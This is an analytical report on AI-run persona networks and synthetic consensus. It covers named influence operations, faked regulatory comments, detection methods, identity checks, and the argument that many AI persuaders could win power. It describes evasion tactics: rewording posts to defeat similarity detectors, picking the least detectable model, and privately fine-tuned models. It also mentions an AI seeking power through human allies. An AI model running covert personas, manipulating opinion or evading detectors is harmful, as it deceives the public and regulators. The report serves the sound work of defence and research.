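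The Russian operation, Dark Clark, went further than any other that OpenAI has disrupted, without using a crowd of fake accounts. Its operators pretended to be a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one event, the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

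OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the first time it had given that rating. But the evidence of impact is a comment by a far-right politician, who may not have needed much persuading. AI also played a modest part, since the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. The deception relied on a single fake authority that schools felt obliged to obey, rather than on many fake peers.

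Dark Clark included a fake research centre in Latin America whose employees did not know whom they were working for. A related tactic is to fake agreement among experts. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described “expert community” (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website named experts who had died before the institute existed, and one living author who had not known that the site was using her name. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank.

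The main cases since 2023 are sorted below by the tests at the start of this section. Investigators have evidence of common control in all of them, though for the data-centre accounts the public has only X's assertion.

| Case | Part played by AI | Did the accounts support one another? | Known audience | Known change in opinions or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Wrote posts | Yes | Not measured | None |
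| Russian bot farm, 2024 | “AI-enhanced” personas | The software allowed it | Not measured | None |
| Iranian meme accounts, 2026 | Some content, or nearly everything, depending on the source | Reported without detail | About 79,400 followers | None |
| IntelEye, 2026 | Ran about 1,000 accounts | No, they took both sides | Not published | None |
| LKM Company, 2025–26 | Wrote and rewrote articles | Yes | Very small | None |
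| Kenyan tweets | Wrote posts | Yes | None outside the network | None |
| X's data-centre accounts, 2026 | Not stated | They shared arguments | Not published | None |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Mostly internal reports | No, it relied on false institutions | Readers of established media | Politicians commented |

The last column is nearly empty partly because changes of opinion are hard to detect. Suppose a network persuades one in a hundred of its readers to support a policy that opinion was evenly divided on. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people who saw the posts and as many similar people who did not. If they could not tell who had seen the posts, and only a tenth of the population had, they would need to survey almost four million people in each of two comparable populations. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026)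 accordingly leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion at all.

### Faked comments to regulators

Some campaigns try to distort an official's count of public opinion without changing public opinion itself. American agencies generally have to invite public comments when they propose a rule. An operator who submits thousands of false comments doesn't need any citizen to read them or agree. The target of social proof here is an official who receives a total, so experiments on how many voices sway a reader are of little use for predicting the official's response.

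The largest known case was carried out without language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, largely using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million against it under invented names.

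The commission repealed the rules, but its chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, so the comments are unlikely to have decided the outcome. Agencies are also supposed to weigh the reasons in comments, not count them as votes. A large total can still matter politically by helping officials justify what they already want to do or by making a doubtful member nervous.

The evidence that a campaign changed a decision is stronger for a recent case in California than for any of the persona networks. In June 2025 the air quality board for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-fired heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The Los Angeles Times later reported that when the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed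 senders, at least three said they had not written the comments.

The margin was only two votes, so the comments could have affected the outcome. But three denials are too few to tell how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and some senders may have signed up and forgotten. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote. The proposal had real opponents, including businesses that lobbied openly, and board members might have voted the same way without the comments. AI probably changes such campaigns most by varying the wording, which makes 20,000 letters look as if they came from the public rather than from one organisation.

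### Which operations come to light

Known cases are a poor sample of all cases, because investigators find the careless ones first. Researchers found fox8 by searching for accounts that had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages by mistake. The LKM network published in unison, and Dark Clark's operators described their work to a company that could read it. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) describes the agent-run campaigns as relatively crude, but that crudeness may be typical of all such campaigns or only of those that get caught.

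To see how strong this bias can be, suppose there are 80 clumsy networks and 20 skilled ones, and investigators catch 90% of the clumsy and 10% of the skilled. They will publish 74 cases, only two of them skilled, and conclude that most operators are incompetent, even though 18 of the 26 networks still running are skilled.

AI companies also see only the operators who use their products. Those who run an open model on their own computers, as the Iranian and Chinese campaigns reportedly did, leave nothing in the records of OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic says that it often interrupts an operation while it is still being built, and that it cannot observe what happens once the posts are live. Some of the low ratings for reach are therefore for networks that never had time to find an audience. Meta's count of the networks it has removed, with 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, likewise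 depends on where Meta has looked and succeeded in finding them as well as on where operators work.

Other biases make the threat seem larger than it is. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for. Internal reports also used misleading calculations to exaggerate the campaigns' success. Sellers of persona networks also have a motive to exaggerate when they write to clients. AI companies and platforms look vigilant when they announce that they have stopped a foreign operation, and governments gain a reason to act against an adversary.

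Cases in which the operator confessed are the most useful for correcting these biases. The University of Zurich's accounts apparently escaped suspicion on a forum with many attentive readers. But each worked alone, and accounts that have to agree with one another in public leave more evidence for a suspicious reader to find.

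## Tests of detection, warnings and identity checks

A countermeasure against a persona network can reduce the number of accounts, reveal that they are not independent, or change how readers respond to them. Deleting most of the accounts may still leave much of their influence. Suppose a forum removes twelve of the fifteen personas in a thread. If readers respond as Asch's students did, the remaining three will have about as much influence as all fifteen had. Under the square-root version of social impact theory, they will have 45% of the original influence. Revealing that the accounts are connected might reduce their influence more, even if none are deleted, since Harkins and Petty's extra speakers lost their advantage once listeners heard that they had worked as a committee.

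### Judging a single post or account

Software that recognises AI-written text cannot identify who controls an account. Even a perfect detector would flag Priya's posts if she used a chatbot to tidy her grammar, and it would miss the consultant's five personas if he wrote all their posts by hand.

Existing detectors also struggle with posts as short as those on most forums. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector, works best on texts of more than 100 words, and uses it for overall estimates rather than verdicts on single documents. *DACTYL* (2025) points out that GPTZero, another popular detector, accepts only texts of at least 250 characters, and that most tweets are much shorter. A persona can also mention free slots on Saturdays in far fewer than 250 characters.

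An operator can make detection harder by training a model on real posts from the forum. *When Detection Fails* (2025) assumes that the operator keeps this model private, and reports that detectors became much less reliable when defenders had no access to it.

Readers do little better than chance at spotting AI-written posts. In a Georgetown University study, 1,122 people compared human and AI-written posts about the 2024 US presidential debate and identified the AI post in 58.6% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing, according to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). They tended to take negative posts for human ones, so the father's furious first message may be a better disguise than the engineer's patient tone. The human posts came from public threads, and UA.News' *Participants recognized AI posts in 58.6% of cases* reports that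 the researchers could not rule out that AI had written some of those too.

Differences too small for a reader to notice in one post can show up across thousands. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compares replies by nine models with human text, using measures of topic and emotion. On Reddit, eight of the models differed from people on all or nearly all of the ten measures that most often separated AI from human text. The ninth, Apertus-8B, differed on only one. An operator who ran the same tests could therefore choose the model that differs least from people.

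Tools that judge whole accounts have more information to use, but they mostly look for automation. In 2018, Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* estimated that accounts with bot-like characteristics shared 66% of tweeted links to popular websites. Its researchers called these accounts "suspected bots" because one study had found their tool, Botometer, to be about 86% accurate. Automation is also a poor sign of deception, since a weather service may post automatically under its own name and a person may run five false identities by hand.

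### Finding coordination across accounts

To find a persona network, investigators have to compare accounts with one another. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes a standard method for detecting campaigns that copy and paste. Software converts each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links any two tweets whose similarity exceeds 0.9, and looks for clusters of linked tweets. This method found 14,213 campaign tweets among those with the hashtag #StopTheSteal, which promoted false claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

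An operator can escape this method by having a model reword each post. Even without being told to reword posts, the campaign agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation scored about 0.9, which is at the cut-off if the two scales are comparable. Investigators could lower the cut-off but would then link more real people who happen to agree.

*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compares campaigns on several continents and finds similar patterns of coordination in all of them. It attributes these patterns to hired posters who do not care about the cause and so put little effort into creating distinctive personas or behaving differently on each account. That explanation may not apply to AI, because a language model can do this tedious work for every account. However, the operator still has to get the personas to support the same position at useful moments,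 which leaves a pattern that better writing does not remove.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, November), tried to find such patterns by combining many unreliable judgements of single posts. Grimme had a GPT model write messages for small campaigns, mixed them into streams of real posts, and tested how well several detectors could tell the two apart. The best was based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often train to classify text. Combining the detectors' verdicts by time, user and topic revealed clear traces of the synthetic campaigns.

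Combining a detector's verdicts on many posts can help moderators notice a campaign. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. In an hour with 240 human posts, it should flag about 24, and the count will usually fall between 15 and 33. If 40 of the 240 posts are instead AI-written posts from a campaign, it should flag about 52, far above that range. The moderators can then be fairly sure that something unusual is happening, although about 20 of the 52 flagged posts come from real people.

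If the consultant adds only five posts to 200 human ones, the expected count rises from about 20 to 24, which could easily occur in an ordinary hour. In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion, that unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign if it spreads a large amount of artificial content at once.

Anne's long posting history could expose her even if a single evening's posts would not. If she has written 100 posts, the detector should flag about 80 of them, compared with about 10 for a typical resident. But this assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If it regularly mistakes one resident's formal English for a machine's, collecting more of that resident's posts will only make the false conclusion look more certain.

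Grimme also applied the method to real posts about the 2024 presidential election, and reported increasing amounts of AI-generated content and of coordinated activity across users, time periods and emerging topics. This evidence is much weaker than that from the synthetic tests, because nobody has a list of which election posts AI wrote. Some of the increase could come from ordinary supporters polishing their posts with chatbots. A televised debate also makes thousands of unconnected people write about the same subject within an hour, which could look like coordination. And since a GPT model wrote the test campaigns, the method may do worse against an operator who uses another model or a specially trained one.

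### When a real movement looks fake

Real activists also coordinate. European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their Instagram and Facebook accounts, and the largest coordinated group they found supported the exiled Iranian opposition figure Reza Pahlavi. Swissinfo's *Manufactured debate* reports that the group's members posted nearly identical text hundreds of times, and that the same misspelled hashtag appeared under posts by several broadcasters in different countries.

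Most of the broadcasters that found this network concluded that the majority of its accounts probably belonged to real members of the Iranian diaspora, although most tests for coordination would have classed it as fake. The German broadcaster Tagesschau also found what looked like a separate set of automated accounts, which posted minutes apart and nearly always included the words "King Reza Pahlavi". To remove the bots without silencing real people, a platform would have had to tell the two groups apart.

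Such mistakes are common when fake groups are much rarer than genuine ones. As an illustration, not an estimate for any platform, suppose 10,000 groups of accounts promote a cause and 100 of them are fake, each controlled by a single operator. A detector catches 90% of the fake groups and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Fake groups | Genuine groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
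| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged groups (15%) are fake. If each genuine group has 50 members, the platform has accused almost 25,000 real people. If a stricter detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine groups and caught 60% of fake ones, slightly more than half of the groups it flagged would be fake, but it would miss 40 fake groups.

The same arithmetic applies to published counts. UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* reports that Cyabra, a social media monitoring company, examined about 168,000 accounts during the 2026 US midterm campaigns and classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated. If Cyabra's method caught 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones, about 7,800 of the 19,300 would be real. The method's error rates may be lower than this, since it combines hundreds of indicators, including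 creation dates, simultaneous posting and repeated talking points.

People also make false accusations without using a detector. After Ukraine attacked data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, many people claimed that accounts supporting Germany's AfD, Donald Trump or Reform UK had fallen silent and must therefore have been Russian bots. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* looked for a decline and found no notable one. Deilmann's *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (2026) adds that many pro-Kremlin networks operate outside Russia anyway.

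A false accusation could be worse for Priya than the original deception. If a label or a rumour marks her as a bot, no one is left to oppose the consultant's five accounts.

### Warning readers in advance

Warnings are meant to change how people respond to the accounts, which stay in place. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested this on 2,353 people who read pro-Russian comments presented as the views of ordinary users. The researchers measured participants' political opinions and how certain they were of them, and tried three forms of inoculation, which prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it.

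Inoculation can be a bare warning, a rebuttal of arguments similar to those people will meet, or a rebuttal of the exact arguments, which is called "refutational-same" inoculation. The astroturfed comments changed opinions. Only refutational-same inoculation protected people, and they soon forgot it, according to a summary by EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks pro-Kremlin disinformation.

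In a companion study, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl found that a few astroturfing comments were enough to bias readers' impression of what the public thought. Again, only the refutational-same warning helped, and its effect was brief.

Neither study isolates the effect of multiple sources, because the comments supplied arguments as well as apparent supporters. But the results suggest that warnings work poorly when they do not refute the argument itself. This is a problem for the residents, because the repair bill and the Saturday slots are real, which leaves no false claim to refute. Even against false claims, the forum's moderators would have to know the consultant's arguments before he posted them, and remind everyone regularly.

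In theory, a general warning about fake accounts should make people trust invented agreement less, but it should also make them trust real agreement less. When Omar saw a 1% chance that the thread was staged, five unanimous supporters left him 81% confident in the sale. If a warning raised that chance to 10% in his mind, he would be only 61% confident. He would discount five real neighbours just as heavily, although their separate judgements would justify 88% confidence.

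More recent field research covers other forms of manipulation. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, researchers bought advertisements on X to show a 30-second video about emotional manipulation to users who had previously shared misinformation. The pool thread is mostly calm and polite, so such training might even make it look more trustworthy.

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of warnings or labels for a group of AI accounts that pose as separate people. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory chats, where participants knew that the agents were programs, yet three agents still seemed to influence them more than one did. If that result holds up, labelling each persona "AI" would not remove the added influence of having several. The label "one operator controls these five accounts" might work better, because readers would learn that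 the accounts are not independent. An experiment could test this by showing participants the same thread with each of these labels and with none.

### Proof of personhood and rate limits

Identity checks try to limit the number of accounts at the start. Proof of personhood is a digital credential which shows that its holder is a real person who has not already obtained one. In a privacy-preserving design, it works roughly as follows:

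1. An issuer checks the applicant in person, by identity document or by a biometric scan, and refuses anyone who already has a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the applicant joins a forum, the phone uses the secret to calculate a code for that forum, along with a mathematical proof that a valid credential lies behind the code. The forum learns nothing about the person's name.
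4. If the same person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same code and the forum refuses. Other forums receive different codes, so they cannot link the person's accounts.

The consultant could then open only one account instead of five. But even if the forum doesn't receive people's names, the issuer may hold passport copies or iris scans that thieves could steal or a government could demand. Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that rules requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They prefer systems that let verified people post anonymously.

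Even a perfect credential shows only that a person exists, not that the person wrote a post or believes it. The consultant could pay four acquaintances to lend him their credentials, or buy stolen ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check from time to time. This would stop some use of stolen credentials, but not a person who is paid to repeat the check.

Renting identities makes large networks more expensive. If a credential cost $20 to rent, the consultant would pay $80 for four, while an operator with 10,000 personas would pay $200,000. Credentials are therefore a better defence against a national campaign than against one staged thread, where a few voices may produce most of the effect. They would still hamper the consultant over time, because he would have to use the same five people in every local dispute, and residents might notice that they always agree.

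Rate limits, which cap how often an account can post or vote, require no identity documents. They work against operators who rely on volume, such as the one behind an account in Kansas that Cyabra says posted nearly 11,000 messages within months of its creation. They would not have affected the University of Zurich's accounts, which each averaged about one post every three days. A limit strict enough to affect those accounts would restrict most active members even more. Reddit's filters caught some of the Zurich accounts by other means.

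### What Reddit and X check

According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit introduced human verification in 2026 but requires it only for accounts it already suspects are not run by a person. This spares most members an identity check, but verification can't catch an AI-operated account that Reddit's detection has missed.

Novaknown also describes a market in old accounts and votes, with one seller charging two cents per upvote. The thirty-one likes on the father's post would cost the consultant 62 cents at that rate. The price does not show how many bought votes Reddit later removes, but replacing them would be cheap.

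In July 2026 Reddit announced that it would use AI against false AI-generated content (Ubergizmo, *Reddit Uses AI To Combat AI-Generated Fake Content*, 2026). In August it gave more moderators access to Rules Hub, an AI-powered tool for managing forum rules, and began restricting what people can see without logging in (Hutchinson, *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, 2026). Reddit provided no evidence about coordinated personas with either announcement.

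Reddit's plan to make more readers log in addresses unauthorised copying of its content rather than synthetic consensus. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that most of this copying happens through logged-out browsing, and that Reddit does not necessarily want to know who its users are, according to BusinessToday's *Reddit plans to restrict access for logged out users*. A login requirement would not hinder Anne and the engineer, who already have accounts.

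X shows where an account appears to be based. This label can expose a foreign operator who hides their connection carelessly, as it did with one of Bogus Bylines' invented journalists, but it would not expose the consultant, who lives in the same country as the residents. X also sells a verification badge by subscription, which makes each persona more expensive but does not show that each badge belongs to a different person.

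### The proposals in the *Science* article

Schroeder and colleagues want to use several measures at once to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover. They do not expect any defence to stop every swarm, and in the same article they raise serious objections to most of these measures.

| Proposal | What it would weaken | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for improbable coordination, with public audits | Number of surviving accounts | Operators can train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, and governments can use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike |
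| Optional "AI shields" that label suspect posts or let users hide them | Apparent independence | Swarms can file false reports to clear their own posts and discredit opponents |
| Openly labelled AI agents that answer verified manipulation | Readers' response | Governments could use them to suppress dissent, and too many would drown out people |
| No advertising revenue for swarm content, and less weight for fake engagement in rankings | Profit and reach | Platforms benefit from inflated activity and may resist |

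The researchers favour monitoring how accounts behave over judging whether their posts are true. This would suit the pool thread, where fake people state correct facts. But the behaviour of Reza Pahlavi's supporters also makes them look like a fake network. Public audits could at least show how many genuine groups a detector flags, if the auditors can establish which groups are genuine.

The proposed shields would score how likely each post is to come from a swarm and give a short explanation. The explanation may matter more than the score. If the engineer's post has a warning, Omar knows to be careful with the engineer, but he will go on counting the other accounts as independent unless the shield shows which ones belong together. He might also assume that any account without a warning has passed a check.

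Schroeder and colleagues also propose testing detectors on simulated swarms, because defenders cannot see how real swarms make decisions. IO Factory shows that researchers can now build such a test. A detector that passes has been shown to recognise only the swarms the test's designers thought of, so it would still need a trial on a real platform.

Their last major proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. It could help with cases like X's claim about Chinese accounts and data centres, for which outsiders have had to take the company's word. To check such a claim, an observatory would need the platform's login records or equally informative data, and without a legal right to them it would depend on the companies it was supposed to check.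 The researchers call for privacy-preserving access for independent researchers. They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to let its owner contest the finding.

Menczer, who co-wrote the article, has separately argued for regulating how AI content spreads instead of how people generate it. A platform could require proof of a post's accuracy or origin before showing it to a large audience. This would limit the reach of unverified posts without restricting ordinary conversation, but any sensible audience threshold would exempt a local forum with a few dozen readers.

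### Legal duties to disclose AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026, as Blochberger reminds advertising agencies in *Wer gibt den KI-Stempel frei?* Four of them bear on personas:

- Companies that provide AI systems for direct conversation with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
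- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to create a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

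Blochberger explains that the user's duty for images, sound and video depends on whether the result could falsely pass as authentic, which the use of an AI tool does not settle. A photograph of a non-existent heating engineer could well meet this test. For the posts, the consultant might argue that he reviewed each one and took editorial responsibility, although he did so in secret. Software markings are of little use for a two-sentence comment, because anyone can retype or paraphrase it.

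California's 2018 bot law covers bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it does not cover bots used to influence a council's decision about a swimming pool. China has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025. Social networks have their own labels for AI content, but UA.News reports that individual comments do not carry them, and comments are where personas are most active.

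A disclosure duty gives regulators grounds to punish an operator whom investigators have already identified. It does less to expose operators, because someone who invents five residents is unlikely to label them as AI-generated. The consultant could also lawfully write the five residents' posts himself under all of these rules, because they require him to disclose only the use of AI, not that one person is behind all five. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews, which *DACTYL* dates to late 2024, comes closer to addressing the deception because it covers fake reviews by people as well as by AI. However, it protects people choosing a product and does not extend to residents deciding what to think about their pool.

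## The argument that many ordinary persuaders can replace a superhuman one

People who worry about AI and political power often imagine a superhuman persuader, a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A less demanding argument holds that an operator would not need one, because many ordinary persuaders could achieve as much between them. It runs as follows:

1. An AI system persuades at least as well as a capable person.
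2. Copies of it are cheap, so one operator can run thousands.
3. Each copy can fit its message to the person it is talking to.
4. When copies pose as separate people who agree, the faked agreement adds to the effect of each.
5. Together, the copies could therefore change the minds of enough people, or of the right people, to win power for whoever controls them.

The first three steps of the argument concern a thousand chatbots working separately. The fourth adds synthetic consensus and the claim that a thousand coordinated personas achieve more than a thousand working alone. The fifth is the hardest to establish because a changed opinion gives nobody power until it leads to a vote, an appointment or an order.

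### Where the argument comes from

Different writers have supplied different steps in this argument. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labels speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that could find the most convincing case for any conclusion and audience. He expected such tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so that public reasoning would get worse but not collapse. But he thought modest gains would matter, such as a program that makes people's requests 30% more likely to succeed. None of his six examples of persuasion tools was a crowd of fake people.

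In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes developed the second and third steps. She argued that friends and partners probably influence people far more than media campaigns do, and that campaigns cannot give each person that much attention, but AI systems could, even if they were no more persuasive than people. In her pessimistic scenario for five years ahead, a state can easily manipulate which view appears to be the majority online, and the main defence is to doubt that anyone is real until you have met them. She guessed that AI persuasion was about a tenth as dangerous as AI systems that seek power for themselves.

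Schroeder and colleagues stated the fourth step most explicitly in their January 2026 *Science* article, writing that a single adversary could run thousands of personas and that a chorus of seemingly independent voices would be more persuasive. They presented the political harms as conditional. UBC News dropped the condition in its university summary, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), which described swarms that “tilt elections—all at machine speed”.

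The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* focuses on the fifth step. It describes a hypothetical AI system that seeks power and helps several ambitious people gain it, backing whichever ones make progress. This plan needs a few loyal allies in high places and does not depend on faked agreement.

### How well one AI persuades one person

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert people at changing others' views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against human experts. In four experiments with 6,923 people, software matched each participant with either an AI system or a human persuader for a text chat. Participants did not know which they were talking to. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy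 proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Further effect of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
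| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for bonuses. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

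In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to raise more. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results strongly support the first step for text chats between strangers. They provide less evidence about speech, or about persuaders whom people already know and trust. The participants were also volunteers whom the researchers paid for their attention.

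The AI's advantage over the experts seems to have come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a chat fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number closely predicted how far opinions moved.

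A persona that poses as a neighbour has to be slowed down in the same way, because nobody types 294 words in a second. The relevant figure for the consultant is therefore the slowed-down AI's roughly 9.7 points. That is still as much as a coached debate champion achieved, and far more than most residents could.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made things up. This is consistent with Harkins and Petty's finding that extra speakers with weak arguments reduce persuasion, because a false claim can still be a strong argument if nobody checks it.

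When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The third step, fitting messages to individuals, may matter less than the argument implies. The Zurich accounts gained no clear advantage from profiling their targets. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that campaigns can shape attitudes simply by producing large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts. A persona must still reply to what the other person has just written, but any competent chatbot can do that.

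### Why these results leave the fourth step open

Every participant in those experiments faced a single persuader, so the results don't show whether a second persuader who agreed with the first would have doubled the effect, added nothing or driven people away. One persuader's success also doesn't make it more likely that adding others would help, because someone who has already moved ten points after one good conversation may have little further to move.

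The results also suggest another reason why a group of personas might succeed. If three personas each make 12 different claims in messages of human length, they make 36 in total, almost as many as the unrestricted AI made. A group can therefore make more claims than a human plausibly would, without any one member seeming inhuman. This would help an operator, but the benefit would come from making more arguments, which is not what the fourth step is about.

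Using three personas on one person would also be inefficient. If three personas with 36 claims were as persuasive as the unrestricted AI, they would move that person by just under 14 points. If each persona were sent to a different person instead, they would move each person by 9.7 points, or 29 in total. The group would do better only if its faked agreement added more than 15 points.

### Spreading personas out or grouping them

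The same comparison applies to any number of personas. Suppose an operator has 1,000 personas, each able to join only one conversation, and each conversation has one real reader. Call the effect of one persona on one reader a unit.

| Personas per conversation | Conversations | Assumed effect on each reader | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| 10 | 100 | 3.16 units (the square-root rule) | about 316 units |
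| 3 | 333 | 8 units | about 2,660 units |

Under the square-root rule of social impact theory, ten personas together have just over three times the effect of one, so grouping them loses more than two thirds of the influence they could have separately. If influence instead rises steeply up to three voices, as in Asch's experiments, grouping more than doubles the total (third row).

If each group of k personas targets one reader and has a total effect of f(k) on that reader, 1,000 personas produce 1,000 × f(k) / k units of effect. Grouping beats spreading out only if f(k) / k is greater than f(1), which means that each persona must have more effect in a group than alone. Even if ten personas together had nine times the effect of one, the operator would do better to send them to ten different people.

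Adding personas can multiply the effect eightfold only if one persona has little effect alone. One opponent barely moved Asch's students, which left plenty of room for three to do better. An eightfold increase on 9.7 points would be 78 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 22. In long private chats, the operator would almost certainly do better to spread the personas out. Grouping them could work better on a busy forum, where readers may pass over a single comment.

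### When attention runs out before personas do

The example assumes that personas are scarce, but the second step of the argument is that they are cheap to create. Suppose the operator can create as many as it likes but can reach only 1,000 readers. Under the square-root rule, assigning ten personas to each reader would produce about 3,160 units, compared with 1,000 for one persona each. Grouping is now worthwhile because the extra personas have no other readers to talk to, so any effect they add is a gain.

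But readers have limited time. If Omar reads ten posts in an evening, an eleventh persona can reach him only by displacing one of those posts. The operator could fill the ten places with posts from one account or from ten, and the multiple-source effect is the difference in how much these options persuade him. The value of faked agreement then depends on this effect, which is the quantity researchers have measured least.

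Getting people's attention also costs more than generating text. Giving a million voters one 14-minute conversation each would take up about 233,000 hours of their time. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, this would cost at least £2.8 million, not including the cost of finding the voters. A wealthy campaign could afford that, but it could hardly pay people to chat with their supposed neighbours without revealing the deception, so a covert operator has to find people who will talk without being paid.

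### The sceptical case

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown because demand, more than supply, limits how much of it people consume. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, but most users see very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of them. AI can also help reliable publishers. Because misleading content is so rare by comparison, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance in its favor.

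This argument works better against fake news websites than against personas. The posts about the pool need not contain misinformation, and nobody has to look for them, because Anne and the engineer post where residents already talk. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility that chatbots could pose as real people and form relationships with their targets, calling it entirely speculative at the time. By 2026, the Zurich experiment and the networks that Anthropic exposed had shown that it was less speculative.

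The sceptics' argument about reach applies more directly to personas. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) call attention the main bottleneck. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, and nine further ones, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that chatbots can match human persuaders when people have to engage with them, but that traditional campaign methods are much easier to scale up.

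Canvassers moved people by seven points in a chat, which seems hard to reconcile with field results near zero. The difference is partly because chat participants were paying attention, and probably also because the effect fades with time. The effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' human persuaders was also close to zero when the researchers checked months later. The AI's effect was still 1.9 points, which suggests that it might do somewhat better than a traditional campaign if it could get the same attention.

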